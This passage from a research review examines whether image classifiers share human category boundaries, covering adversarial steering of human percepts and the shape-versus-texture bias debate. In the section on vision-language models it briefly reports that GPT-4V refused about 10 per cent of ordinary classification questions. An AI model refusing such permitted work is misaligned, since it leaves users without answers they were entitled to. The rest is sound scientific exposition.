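Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, asked whether a network could find small image changes that alter what people see. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with adversarially trained versions. In adversarial training, a program repeatedly alters the training images so that the network mislabels them, and the network learns to give the correct label anyway.

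They measured the size of a change as:

size = √(sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the image)

Each image had 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, so the largest possible change was about 388. Two unrelated photographs were typically about 130 apart. Gaziv and colleagues focused on changes of up to 30, because random noise of that size does not usually stop people from recognising an object. A change of 30 spread evenly across an image would alter each number by about 8 per cent of its range.

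The researchers used each network to calculate changes that would move an image out of its category, then showed people the changed images for 200 milliseconds. People chose from nine categories, such as "dog", "bird" and "crab". Changes calculated with the ordinary network had little effect on people's choices. With a network adversarially trained on changes of size 3, a change of size 30 led people to choose a different category about 90 per cent of the time. Showing the images for anywhere between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

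The researchers also used the network to change images so that people would see a particular category, such as making a dog look like a bird. People chose the intended category about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance. Mixing in part of a real photograph from the intended category had no such effect when the total change was equally small. The network's changes worked about as well on photographs from the internet and social media, where people chose the intended category 55 per cent of the time.

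These results are strong evidence that the adversarially trained network and people are sensitive to some of the same changes. If their boundaries were unrelated, a change that moved an image across the network's boundary would usually look like noise to a person. But people were disrupted as often as a second network with the same training only when the changes were about twice as large. In the directions computed from the first network, the human boundary was therefore roughly twice as far away as the second network's.

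The method would also miss a small change to an image that altered what people see but not the network's answer. Gaziv and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the network may predict changes in human perception that do not occur.

Later work supports the advantage of adversarially trained networks. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), people were better at classifying images generated from such networks than images generated from ordinary ones. But ordinary networks can still be relevant to human perception. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that subtle changes designed to mislead networks could also influence people's choices. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that common attacks produce images that fool people too. A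 network that changes its answer on such an image may not be making a mistake, so the original label is not a reliable standard for judging it.

### Where adversarially trained networks disagree

If adversarial training gave networks human category boundaries, different networks trained this way should agree with one another wherever people do. To look for disagreements, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images, each of which made two of four leading adversarially trained classifiers favour different categories, such as "lion" and "race car". Ten people then judged each image, choosing between the same two categories.

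Each classifier agreed with people between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The average had to be 50 per cent, however well the classifiers matched people, because whenever a person chose one of the two categories, exactly one of the two classifiers agreed. One classifier could still have scored well above the others. In simulations where one classifier's preferences matched people's, it agreed with them on about 86 to 88 per cent of its images. No classifier came near that in the real experiment, so none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others.

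Better evidence of a general gap comes from 17 other adversarially trained classifiers that were not used to create the images. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. Two of these classifiers agreed with each other only 67.2 per cent of the time. Since the classifiers differ from one another about as much as they differ from people, they do not seem to share a single boundary that differs from the human one.

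The classifiers that best resisted adversarial changes did not place their boundaries noticeably closer to people's, although 17 classifiers is a small sample for detecting such a relationship. Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training controls a network's answers only for images very close to its training images. It does not directly constrain where the boundary falls in the large space between a lion and a race car.

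This limits what the earlier steering experiments imply but does not contradict them, because a network can find some image changes that move people across a category boundary without sharing all of their boundaries. Reznik and colleagues searched for disagreement, so networks and people differ more often on their images than on ordinary photographs. Their classifiers had also learned to resist a different kind of change, which limits how much any single pixel value can vary. Gaziv and colleagues had already found that networks trained this way were significantly worse at steering people.

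### Matching the average person or one person

Most of these comparisons treat people as a group, but a model can match the group's average without matching anyone in it. The two people discussed earlier have duck–rabbit boundaries at 0.40 and 0.56. A model with a boundary at 0.48 matches their average, but it disagrees with the first person about images between 0.40 and 0.48, and with the second about images between 0.48 and 0.56. A model with a boundary at 0.40 misses the average by 0.08 but matches the first person. Hu and colleagues report only group averages, so it is unclear whether any of their 19 participants had a boundary where the classifiers did.

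The two goals also need different benchmarks. Suppose that 90 per cent of people call an image a lion and the rest call it a race car. A model that always gives the majority answer agrees with a randomly chosen person 90 per cent of the time. Two randomly chosen people agree less often:

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, or 82 per cent

A model of the average person can therefore predict an individual's answer better than another individual can. In Reznik and colleagues' experiment, the majority answer of nine people predicted the tenth person's answer 85.9 per cent of the time, compared with 81.3 per cent for a single other person. The 17 classifiers scored below both figures, so the normal variation between people can't explain their disagreement with the majority.

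A model needs information about a person to predict their answers better than the majority answer does. Wei and colleagues first trained their digit classifiers on everyone's answers, which improved the classifiers' predictions by about 20 percentage points. Further training on one person's answers added about 5 points on average and improved predictions for 241 of the 246 people. The improvement was greatest for the images that people disagreed about most. In the version with faces, training on one person's answers added between 1 and 3.5 points, depending on the classifier.

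Most of what the classifiers learned from people was therefore common to the group. The individual gains might be larger with more data, since each person had answered only about 475 questions about digits. Some of the gain may also come from response habits rather than perception. If a person tends to press "7" when unsure, training a classifier on that person's answers would make them easier to predict, even if the person saw the digits exactly as everyone else did.

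Wei and colleagues then tested whether they could use these differences to make two people label the same image differently. They trained a separate model for each of 18 people and generated images that two people's models labelled as different digits. Compared with the original images, the share of images that split a pair of people between the two intended digits rose by about 3 percentage points. When a pair did split, the share of cases in which each person chose the digit their model predicted rose by about 12 points. The models had captured something specific to each person, but this gave the researchers only limited control over people's answers.

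Gaziv and colleagues did not determine which of their effects are common to everyone. They pooled the answers of 119 people, and some images had answers from only two. A 60 per cent success rate could mean that most people see the intended category in most images, or that each image works on only some people. Many more people would need to judge each image to distinguish these possibilities.

Another approach is to use a person's own answers to decide which image to show next. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025) changed a photograph in directions taken from an adversarially trained network. After each trial, they adjusted the size of the change according to whether the person had noticed it. This locates the point where two images begin to look different, which is a discrimination threshold rather than a category boundary. The procedure can also use answers from other tasks. If people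 named the object instead, it could trace one person's category boundary without assuming that the network's boundary was in the same place.

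## Do networks go by texture where people go by shape?

Standard image classifiers usually go by texture, while people go by shape. When an image combines the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant, people almost always see a cat, while most classifiers trained on ordinary photographs label it an elephant. Much of the difference comes from how researchers train the networks, and some later models are much closer to people.

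People start relying on shape early. In 1988, Landau, Smith and Jones showed children an unfamiliar object, called it a "dax", and asked which of several other objects was also a dax. The children most often picked an object of the same shape, even when its size or surface texture was different. This preference depends on the kind of word. In 1992, the same researchers found that 5-year-olds applied new adjectives to objects with the same texture.

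Learning a new name differs from recognising a familiar object. A child who hears "dax" for the first time has one example and must guess which features the word depends on. An adult looking at a cat with elephant skin already knows both animals, and the shape matches one while the texture matches the other. The finding about children therefore doesn't show which cue adults use to recognise a cat.

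### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this by putting shape and texture in conflict. They collected photographs of objects on white backgrounds and of textures, such as elephant skin. Many manufactured objects have no distinctive surface, so for these they used many copies of the object together, such as rows of bottles, as the texture.

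They combined the photographs by style transfer, in which a program repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to meet two goals. The first is for a trained network to respond to the image as it does to the cat photograph at each position, which preserves the cat's outline. The second is for the image to match the elephant skin in how often different visual features occur together, regardless of position. The result is a cat covered in grey wrinkles.

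The photographs came from 16 categories, including bear, bottle, car and clock. The researchers used only photographs that all four networks they tested had labelled correctly. There were five images for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. The researchers left 80 of these out of the analysis because their shape and texture came from the same category.

Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, according to the detailed procedure (the main text gives 300). A burst of visual noise followed, to limit further processing in the brain, and people then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that match either cue:

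shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

For example, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, gave these images to a standard ResNet-50. Out of every 1,000 images, its answer matched the shape for 117, the texture for 484 and neither for 399. Shape bias leaves out the 399 other answers, so it was 117 / (117 + 484), or 19.5 per cent.

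In the original experiment, people had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent. Of the four networks, VGG-16 scored 17.2 per cent, ResNet-50 22.1, GoogLeNet 31.2 and AlexNet 42.9. Geirhos and colleagues also tried a cruder method, cutting a texture photograph to the outline of an object. People still went by shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker. Researchers dispute how cleanly style transfer separates shape from texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives examples of textures that still contain traces of an object's shape.

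### The same image on both sides of a boundary

A simple model shows how cue preference moves a category boundary. Suppose that outline and texture can each vary from −1 (fully cat) to +1 (fully elephant), and that an observer answers "elephant" when this score is above 0:

score = shape weight × outline + texture weight × texture

Suppose also that a person weights shape at 0.8 and texture at 0.2, while a network weights them at 0.3 and 0.7. For an image with an outline of −0.5 and a texture of +0.5, the person's score is −0.3 and the network's is +0.2, so the person classifies the image as a cat and the network classifies it as an elephant.

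Suppose the images in a series all have a full cat outline, while the texture changes from fur to elephant skin. The network's score reaches 0 when the texture is at 0.43, about 71 per cent of the way along the series. The person's score is still −0.6 at the end, so the person answers "cat" throughout and has no boundary in this series. But in an ordinary morph from cat to elephant, where outline and texture change together, the network and the person both switch exactly at the midpoint.

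The cue-conflict images are at one extreme of this model, combining the full outline of one category with the full texture of another. An observer's label for such an image shows which side of the observer's boundary it falls on, but not how far away the boundary is. In the model, a network with a texture weight of 0.55 and one with a weight of 0.95 would both label the cat with elephant skin "elephant", although their boundaries are far apart.

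### Photographs that reward texture

Networks prefer texture partly because it is enough to classify most ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show an outline. Its top five answers still included the correct label for 70 per cent of the photographs.

To make texture useless as a cue, they then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, using a different style-transfer program from the one that made the test images. When they trained and tested the patch-based network on these pictures, its score fell to 10 per cent. A ResNet-50 trained on them had a shape bias of 81 per cent, compared with 22 per cent after training on the original photographs. The architecture was the same, so the images must explain the difference. However, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) found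 in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that such training barely improved recognition from the arrangement of an object's parts.

Hermann and colleagues showed that less artificial changes to the training images also increase shape bias. Developers usually train classifiers on random crops, which can cover as little as 8 per cent of a photograph and often cut off the outline of the object. When the researchers instead used crops from the centre of each photograph, shape bias rose in all four architectures they tested. In ResNet-50, it rose from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent.

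They also altered the colours of the training photographs, blurred them and added noise, all of which make texture less reliable. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 as they added the changes one by one.

| Training | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 76.9 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 76.8 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 75.9 |
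| + crops covering at least 64% of the photograph | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| + alterations to more of the photographs | 55.2 | 72.0 |
| + three times as much training | 62.2 | 71.1 |

The later changes somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs, where texture is a useful cue. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training and found that those with a higher shape bias tended to be less accurate on ImageNet.

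Ordinary ImageNet networks encode shape, even though they have a low shape bias and give shape little weight in their answers. Hermann and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the shape or texture category from these networks' internal activity. From AlexNet's convolutional layers, the classifiers identified the shape 77.9 per cent of the time and the texture 65.6 per cent, where chance was 6.25 per cent. Shape became harder to read in the final layers.

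### Training task, architecture and size

The training task has a smaller effect. Hermann and colleagues trained the same architectures on different tasks, then retrained only their last layers to name ImageNet objects. Learning to tell how far an image had been rotated raised shape bias from 29.8 to 47.0 per cent in AlexNet and from 21.9 to 32.3 per cent in ResNet-50. SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar embeddings to altered versions of the same image, produced a shape bias of 37.0 per cent in ResNet-50. But ordinary training with labels reached 40.4 per cent with the same alterations, so the alterations probably mattered more than the task.

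To test the effect of architecture, the researchers compared a ResNet-50 with a version that used attention instead of convolution. Convolution applies the same small filters across the whole image, while attention weights nearby positions according to their content. The original ResNet-50 scored 23.2 per cent and the attention version scored 20.2. The brain-inspired CORnet-S scored 20.3.

Architecture made more difference in CLIP, which is trained on captioned images. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) measured a shape bias of about 21 per cent for a CLIP model built on ResNet-50 and about 60 per cent for one built on a large vision transformer, which relies on attention throughout. The transformer was also bigger, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of architecture.

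The same study suggests that captions alone do not produce a shape bias, because CLIP's ResNet-50, which was trained on captions, scored about the same as the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, which scored 22 per cent. Training on object labels can also undo a preference for shape. A CLIP transformer's score fell from about 60 to 32 per cent after further training on ImageNet. But language may help in other forms. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a marked shift towards shape when language guided the training of standard image networks. It used cue-conflict images made from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, so its results are not directly comparable with the others.

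The evidence on whether scale increases shape bias is mixed. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reports a shape bias of 87 per cent for a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters trained on 4 billion images, and 42 per cent for a much smaller one trained on fewer images. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025), more data alone made little difference. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 32 per cent after training on 280,000 images and 34 per cent after training on 1.5 million. Neither comparison varies only the number of parameters.

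### Classifying by generating

Models that generate images have the highest shape-bias scores. Jaini and colleagues used Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which learn to turn noise into a picture that fits a text, as classifiers. They added noise to a cue-conflict image and had the model reconstruct it once for each of the 16 categories, using a text such as "A bad photo of a cat". They took the category whose reconstruction was closest to the original as the model's answer. Imagen had a shape bias of 99 per cent and Stable Diffusion 93. Parti, which generates images differently, scored 92. Individual people ranged from 92 to 99.

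These models also differ from ordinary classifiers in their data, size and use of language. Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise was important, because it hides fine texture more than outlines. To test this, they trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with similar noise. Its shape bias rose from 21 to 78 per cent when the test images were also noisy, and to 57 per cent when they were not. The 57 per cent is the better measure of what the network learned, because noise in the test images also hides texture. Gavrikov and colleagues raised the shape bias of an already trained model, LLaVA-NeXT 7B, from 59 to as much as 89.5 per cent just by adding noise to the test images.

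The noise therefore explains part of the generative models' advantage, but generation itself may also play a role. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) varied the balance between learning to generate images and learning to label them within one type of model. Each model then adjusted cue-conflict images towards versions to which it assigned a higher probability. Depending on the balance, the adjustments strengthened either the texture or the shape, which is evidence that the training goal also affects cue preference.

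### Where models stood in 2025 and 2026

Most published scores are from before 2025 and describe models that developers have since replaced. The table gives the year of each report.

| Observer | Shape bias (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 96 | Geirhos and colleagues, 2018 |
| Four standard ImageNet classifiers | 17–43 | Geirhos and colleagues, 2018 |
| Generative classifiers | 92–99 | Jaini and colleagues, 2023 |
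| GPT-4V | 48 | Gavrikov and colleagues, 2024 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 64 | Gavrikov and colleagues, 2024 |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68 | Gavrikov and colleagues, 2024 |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 74 | Gavrikov and colleagues, 2024 |
| Children aged 4 to 6 | 88 | Lu and colleagues, 2025 |
| Typical image networks | 20–40 | Lu and colleagues, 2025 |

GPT-4V and the three models below it in the table are vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model. Gavrikov and colleagues asked them to pick the best of 16 labels for each image. Most of the vision-language models they tested went by shape more often than texture, though less often than people. GPT-4V was an exception, but it refused to answer about 10 per cent of the questions.

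In 2025, Lu and colleagues found that a network trained on images that imitate infants' developing eyesight had a shape bias of 90 per cent. This was higher than the score of any other model in their comparison, which included large vision-language models, but lower than the 99 per cent that Imagen had reached in 2023.

Lu and colleagues also tested three commercial and open models on a different task, finding shapes hidden in the layout of natural scenes. ChatGPT-4o identified 15 per cent of the shapes, Gemini 2.0 Flash 21 per cent and Llama 4 Scout 12 per cent, even though the prompt told them to look for a shape. These figures measure how well a model finds a hidden shape, so they are not shape-bias scores. The 2026 studies of cue preference used research networks, and no cue-conflict scores appear to exist for the leading models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether those models go by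 shape as consistently as people do.

### Changing the preference with a prompt

A vision-language model can be told to attend to one cue, much as a person can try to. Gavrikov and colleagues replaced their neutral question with "Identify the primary shape in the image" or the same sentence with "texture" in place of "shape". The shape prompt often made little difference to the answers, while the texture prompt changed more of them.

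The researchers then had a language model write new prompts, told it the resulting shape bias and accuracy, and asked it to try again. InternVL-Chat 1.1 had a shape bias of 68 per cent with the neutral question. The best prompts lowered this to 49 per cent or raised it to 72, with little change in accuracy. The researchers searched for these prompts using the test images, so the prompts might have less effect on new images.

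The wording of labels may matter too. Jaini and colleagues measured a shape bias of 80 per cent for CLIP when they used one wording for each label and 57 per cent when they combined 80 wordings. Gavrikov and colleagues found almost no such effect, with scores of 60 or 61 per cent for the same type of CLIP network under three labelling methods.

Instructions also have a limited effect on people. Gavrikov and colleagues report that when Geirhos and colleagues asked another ten people to ignore the shape and choose the texture, those people still had a shape bias of about 70 per cent. Asking people to ignore the texture made almost no difference, since they already chose the shape nearly every time. In the weighted model above, such an instruction would change a cue's weight and so move the boundary, even for the same observer and images. People and models therefore need to be given the same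 instruction when they are compared.

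## Does the shape and texture test measure what it claims to?

The test measures, somewhat imprecisely, which cue an observer follows when shape and texture disagree. Researchers have often used it as evidence of how observers recognise ordinary objects, which it does not show. For example, a network that calls a cat with elephant skin an elephant might still recognise a normal cat with the fur texture removed, or from its outline alone.

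Preference, reliance and ability are separate properties. Preference is which cue an observer follows when shape and texture point to different categories. Reliance is how much accuracy the observer loses when a cue is missing. Ability is how well the observer recognises objects from one cue alone.

Preference and reliance can differ in the simple model from the previous section. Its network gave outline a weight of 0.3 and texture 0.7. An ordinary cat has a value of −1 on both cues, so it scores −1 and the network answers "cat". With texture removed and counted as 0, the score is −0.3, which is still "cat". This network follows texture in every full conflict but loses no accuracy without it. If it needed a score at least 0.5 away from 0 to answer, it would give no answer for the cat without texture. It would then rely heavily on texture, though its preference would be unchanged.

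### Are the test images fair?

Style transfer copies colour and fragments of outline along with texture, as Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. One of their examples is a boat with the "texture" of a chair. A network that answers "chair" could be responding to fragments of the chair's outline.

The texture also covers the background, while the shape appears only once. This gives texture an advantage, because convolutional networks combine evidence from the whole image. Doshi and colleagues masked the background, leaving texture only inside the object, and tested 86 models on the resulting images. Shape-bias scores rose substantially across the models. For ordinary networks, masking raised the score about as much as training on stylised images did, even though it left the networks unchanged.

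One defence of the original test is that a mask makes the silhouette easier to see as well as removing texture. The result still shows that a score of 22 per cent describes a network's response to one set of images, not a fixed property of the network.

The human side of the comparison has problems too. People answered by clicking on icons of object silhouettes, and Burgert and colleagues suspect this nudged them towards shape. The researchers did not measure the size of this effect, and it could not explain the networks' answers.

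*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* reports better evidence from 22 people who were asked to name both the shape and the texture in the original images. They named 78 per cent of the shapes correctly but only 42 per cent of the textures. They also agreed more about shape than about texture (0.73 versus 0.29 on a version of kappa for more than two raters). If people can't tell what a texture is, they may answer with the shape for that reason rather than because they prefer shape.

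For a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that a person recognises the shape 78 per cent of the time and the texture 42 per cent of the time, independently, and picks at random when they recognise both. They would have a shape bias of about 71 per cent without preferring either cue. The people in the original experiment scored 96 per cent, so hard-to-recognise textures probably explain part of their shape bias, but not all.

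The networks often named textures that people could not identify, which makes the networks' behaviour more striking. The original claim therefore still holds as a claim about preference. On these images, standard ImageNet classifiers usually classify by texture and people usually classify by shape, though the size of the gap is less certain.

### What a ratio leaves out

Shape bias is calculated only from answers that match an image's shape or texture, so it does not measure how often an observer recognises either. A model that names the shape in 8 per cent of images and the texture in 2 per cent has a shape bias of 8 / (8 + 2), or 80 per cent. The score would be the same for a model that gave each kind of answer ten times as often, naming the shape in 80 per cent of images and the texture in 20 per cent. A model's score can also rise because it has become worse at recognising texture, even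 if it is no better at recognising shape.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* measures the two abilities separately, using a new set of images called REFINED-BIAS. The set has ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive textures, such as strawberries. The shape images show each object as white contours on a black background. The texture images show rearranged patches from inside the object. Each image therefore contains only one of the two cues. People found these images much easier. Accuracy was 99 per cent for shape and 87 per cent for texture, and agreement was 0.98 and 0.80.

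The researchers also changed the scoring. The original test considers only 16 categories, so a network whose first choice is "rabbit" can get credit for "cat" if "rabbit" is not among them. The new measure ranks all of the network's labels and records where the correct one comes:

sensitivity = average of 1 / (rank of the correct label)

Sensitivity here means the ability to use a cue, not the slope of a psychometric function. Each image scores 1 divided by the rank the network gives its correct label, and the scores are averaged across images. A network that ranked the correct labels of three images first, second and tenth would score (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or 0.53.

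Limiting the labels to 16 categories makes little difference for a standard ResNet-50, whose shape bias on the original images was 22 per cent with those categories and 19 per cent with all labels. The new images and the separate scores make more difference, as these results for ResNet-50s with different training show.

| Training | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.56 | 0.57 |
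| With mixed or partly erased images (8 networks) | 0.74–0.85 | 0.60–0.74 |
| Adversarial (12 networks) | 0.43–0.67 | 0.50–0.55 |

The standard network used shape and texture about equally well, although it shows a strong texture bias on the original test. Training on mixed images improved its use of both cues. Adversarial training, which greatly raises shape bias on the original images, mostly lowered sensitivity to both cues. The most heavily trained of these networks scored only 0.43 for shape, so its higher shape bias did not come from better use of shape.

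The comparison between architectures also changes. Swin, a vision transformer that first combines information from nearby patches and then from wider areas, was more sensitive to shape than a plain vision transformer, although the original test had given it a lower shape preference. In a basic check of the results, a network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels scored 0.72 for texture and 0.05 for shape, as expected.

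REFINED-BIAS has its own weakness, because its shape and texture scores come from different objects. A network might do better on the shape images because hourglasses are easier to recognise than strawberries. The researchers calculate a "shape preference" from the two scores, but no image puts the cues in conflict, so the figure only compares how well the network recognises each cue.

The researchers also judge their test partly by whether it gives the results they expected. Training meant to encourage the use of shape raised the new preference score in all four groups of networks where they predicted a rise. On the original images, only one of these groups showed a statistically significant rise, and the networks trained on mixed or partly erased images moved towards texture. But when the researchers repeated the new test with less distinctive categories, none of the four groups showed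 a significant rise. The sensitivity scores are therefore good evidence that standard networks can use outlines, but the exact balance between shape and texture depends on the chosen objects.

### The same pieces in a different order

A network could recognise many outlines from a telltale part, such as an ear, without registering how the parts fit together. Doshi and colleagues used visual anagrams to test whether networks register this arrangement. Each anagram is a pair of images made from the same 16 square patches, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other.

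An image generator creates each pair by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. At each step, it computes one change that would make the current image look more like a wolf and another that would make a rearranged version of it look more like an elephant, then combines the two. The finished images contain identical pieces, so a viewer can tell the wolf from the elephant only by how the pieces are arranged.

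The test has 72 pairs of images drawn from nine animal categories, and a model gets credit only if it names both images in a pair correctly. A model that did not use the arrangement would give the same answer to both images and fail. Because both answers must be right, a model that named 80 per cent of single images correctly would score only 64 per cent if its errors were independent. Random guessing among the nine categories would score 1 in 81, or about 1.2 per cent.

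| Model | Both images correct (%) |
|---|---|
| SigLIP, vision transformer trained on captioned images | 78 |
| EVA-CLIP, larger vision transformer trained on captioned images | 78 |
| DINOv2, vision transformer trained without labels | 61 |
| Vision transformer trained on object labels | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 17 |
| Networks limited to small patches | 1–6 |

The best models approached the score of people who saw each image for 750 milliseconds. The SigLIP model and the transformer trained on object labels scored 54 points apart, though both were about 75 per cent accurate on ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide to this ability.

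Small features created where two patches meet probably don't explain the models' scores, because the networks limited to small patches could have used them and still scored close to chance. Doshi and colleagues also restricted the flow of information inside DINOv2. Its score fell sharply when each patch could draw only on patches one or two steps away, especially when they applied this limit in the middle layers, but hardly changed when each patch could draw only on patches further away. This is strong evidence that DINOv2 recognises the animals by combining distant parts of the image.

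Shape bias only moderately predicts this ability. The two scores correlated at 0.64 across the 86 models, so each accounts for about 41 per cent of the variation in the other. Training on stylised images, adversarial training and a method that silences all but the most active units each raised shape bias substantially but improved performance on the anagrams little or not at all.

The comparison doesn't establish why some models do well, because the models differ in training data and size as well as training task. The test is also small, with 72 pairs, and all the images came from one generator. Even so, a ResNet-50 that solves only 12 of the pairs is clearly poor at using the arrangement of parts. As a claim about ability, the original claim is wrong if it means that networks can't use shape. If "shape" means the overall configuration of an object, the claim holds for many standard networks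 but not for the best models in this test.

### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues altered ordinary photographs so that one cue was weaker and no cue pointed to a wrong category. They used 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories and four alterations:

- To reduce texture, they applied a filter that averages nearby pixels of similar colour, which smooths fur but keeps strong edges.
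- To disrupt global shape, they cut the photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the squares, each about 75 pixels wide.
- To disrupt local shape, they shuffled a 6 by 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, which also breaks up parts such as ears and wheels.
- To remove colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

Each of the 20 participants saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and then chose from 16 written category names or a button marked "not clear". The written names avoided the problem with the silhouette icons. The table shows the percentage of original accuracy that people and four of the models retained.

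| Observer | Texture reduced | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 97 | 76 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80 | 83 | 28 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87 | 94 | 62 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 89 | 87 | 24 | 99 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95 | 96 | 76 | 98 |

A network that only counted small patches of texture should lose little accuracy when an image is shuffled, because nearly all the patches are still there. The basic ResNet-50 lost 72 per cent of its accuracy on the finer grid, far more than it lost when texture was removed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. People were also most affected by the finer grid, but much less than the network was.

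The choice of photographs may have exaggerated this contrast. Burgert and colleagues mostly chose ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Suppose "cat" leads the next label by 6 points in one photograph and by 2 in another. An alteration that lowers the score for "cat" by 4 points changes the answer only for the second. Confidently classified photographs can therefore withstand a mild alteration, such as smoothing, but may still be misclassified after a drastic one.

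A separate analysis in the same study covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes and partly addresses this concern. On average, a ResNet-50 kept 62 per cent of its accuracy when texture was reduced and 24 per cent when local shape was disrupted. The gap shrank from 52 points to 38, but 88 per cent of the classes still depended more on local shape, so the selection did not create the overall pattern. It probably made the network look less dependent on texture than it is, although the larger number of labels could also explain the smaller gap.

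Shuffling also creates a grid of artificial edges, which can lower a network's accuracy even if the object is intact. When Burgert and colleagues drew the edges from an 8 by 8 shuffle onto unshuffled photographs, the basic ResNet-50 retained 54 per cent of its accuracy, compared with 7 per cent after actual shuffling. The edges could account for up to half of the loss. Networks may also do better on shuffled images if they were trained on similar ones. Modern training often includes images with pieces erased or replaced, which could partly explain why the second ResNet-50 did so much better.

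The most serious problem is that the alterations were not equally strong. By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, the texture filter left about 52 per cent of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18 per cent of the shape. Accuracy might fall further after shuffling simply because shuffling was the stronger alteration.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They argue that percentages of "shape" and "texture" have no common scale, since moving a photograph sideways by five pixels sharply lowers its shape score without making the object any harder to recognise. Instead, they described every photograph with the same hand-designed measurements and calculated how well these separated the 16 categories:

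damage = 1 − (separation after the alteration / separation before it)

Separation is the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them. Damage is the fraction of separation lost, so a fall from 4 to 3 would be damage of 0.25. The researchers then compared blurring, which reduces texture, with a smooth warping of the image, which distorts shape without cutting it into squares. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

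This result does not settle the question either. Blurring also weakened the outlines, reducing the two measures of shape to 79 and 57 per cent of their original values at a typical setting, so some of the loss may come from the damage to shape. The damage scale also depends on measurements that may not match the information people or networks use. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion applies only to the alterations, models, photographs and measurements they used.

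Part of the dispute is about what counts as texture. Fragments of a chair leg or a clock face count as texture in the cue-conflict images, but Burgert and colleagues would call them local shape. Both interpretations are consistent with a network that depends heavily on small and medium-sized details.

It is therefore unproven that ImageNet networks rely mainly on texture to recognise ordinary objects. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that reducing texture hurts the basic ResNet-50 more than it hurts people. The network lost 20 per cent of its accuracy, while people lost 2 per cent. But the network also lost more accuracy than people under every other alteration, and the gap was widest when local shape was altered.

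### Medical and satellite images

Reliance also depends on what a network has learned to classify. Burgert and colleagues trained separate ResNet-50s on five collections of medical images and five of satellite or aerial images, then applied similar alterations. Because the collections had different numbers of categories, they measured how much of the accuracy above chance each network retained:

retained accuracy = (accuracy after alteration − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

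For example, if accuracy falls from 90 to 70 per cent in a task with two equally common categories, half of the above-chance accuracy remains ((70 − 50) / (90 − 50)).

Removing colour reduced performance more than any other change in most of the medical image collections, including those of skin lesions and blood cells. The exception was chest X-rays, which have no colour. Reducing texture caused moderate losses for blood cells and tissue samples but had little effect for skin lesions and retinal images.

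In all five satellite collections, reducing texture lowered performance a lot, and removing colour also lowered it. Disrupting shape did less harm than it did with everyday photographs. Fields and residential areas have characteristic surface patterns but no standard outline, so texture is a sensible cue for recognising them. Satellite classifiers built from a network already trained on ImageNet relied somewhat more on shape and less on texture and colour.

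## Are models that resemble human perception more robust, and do they generalise better?

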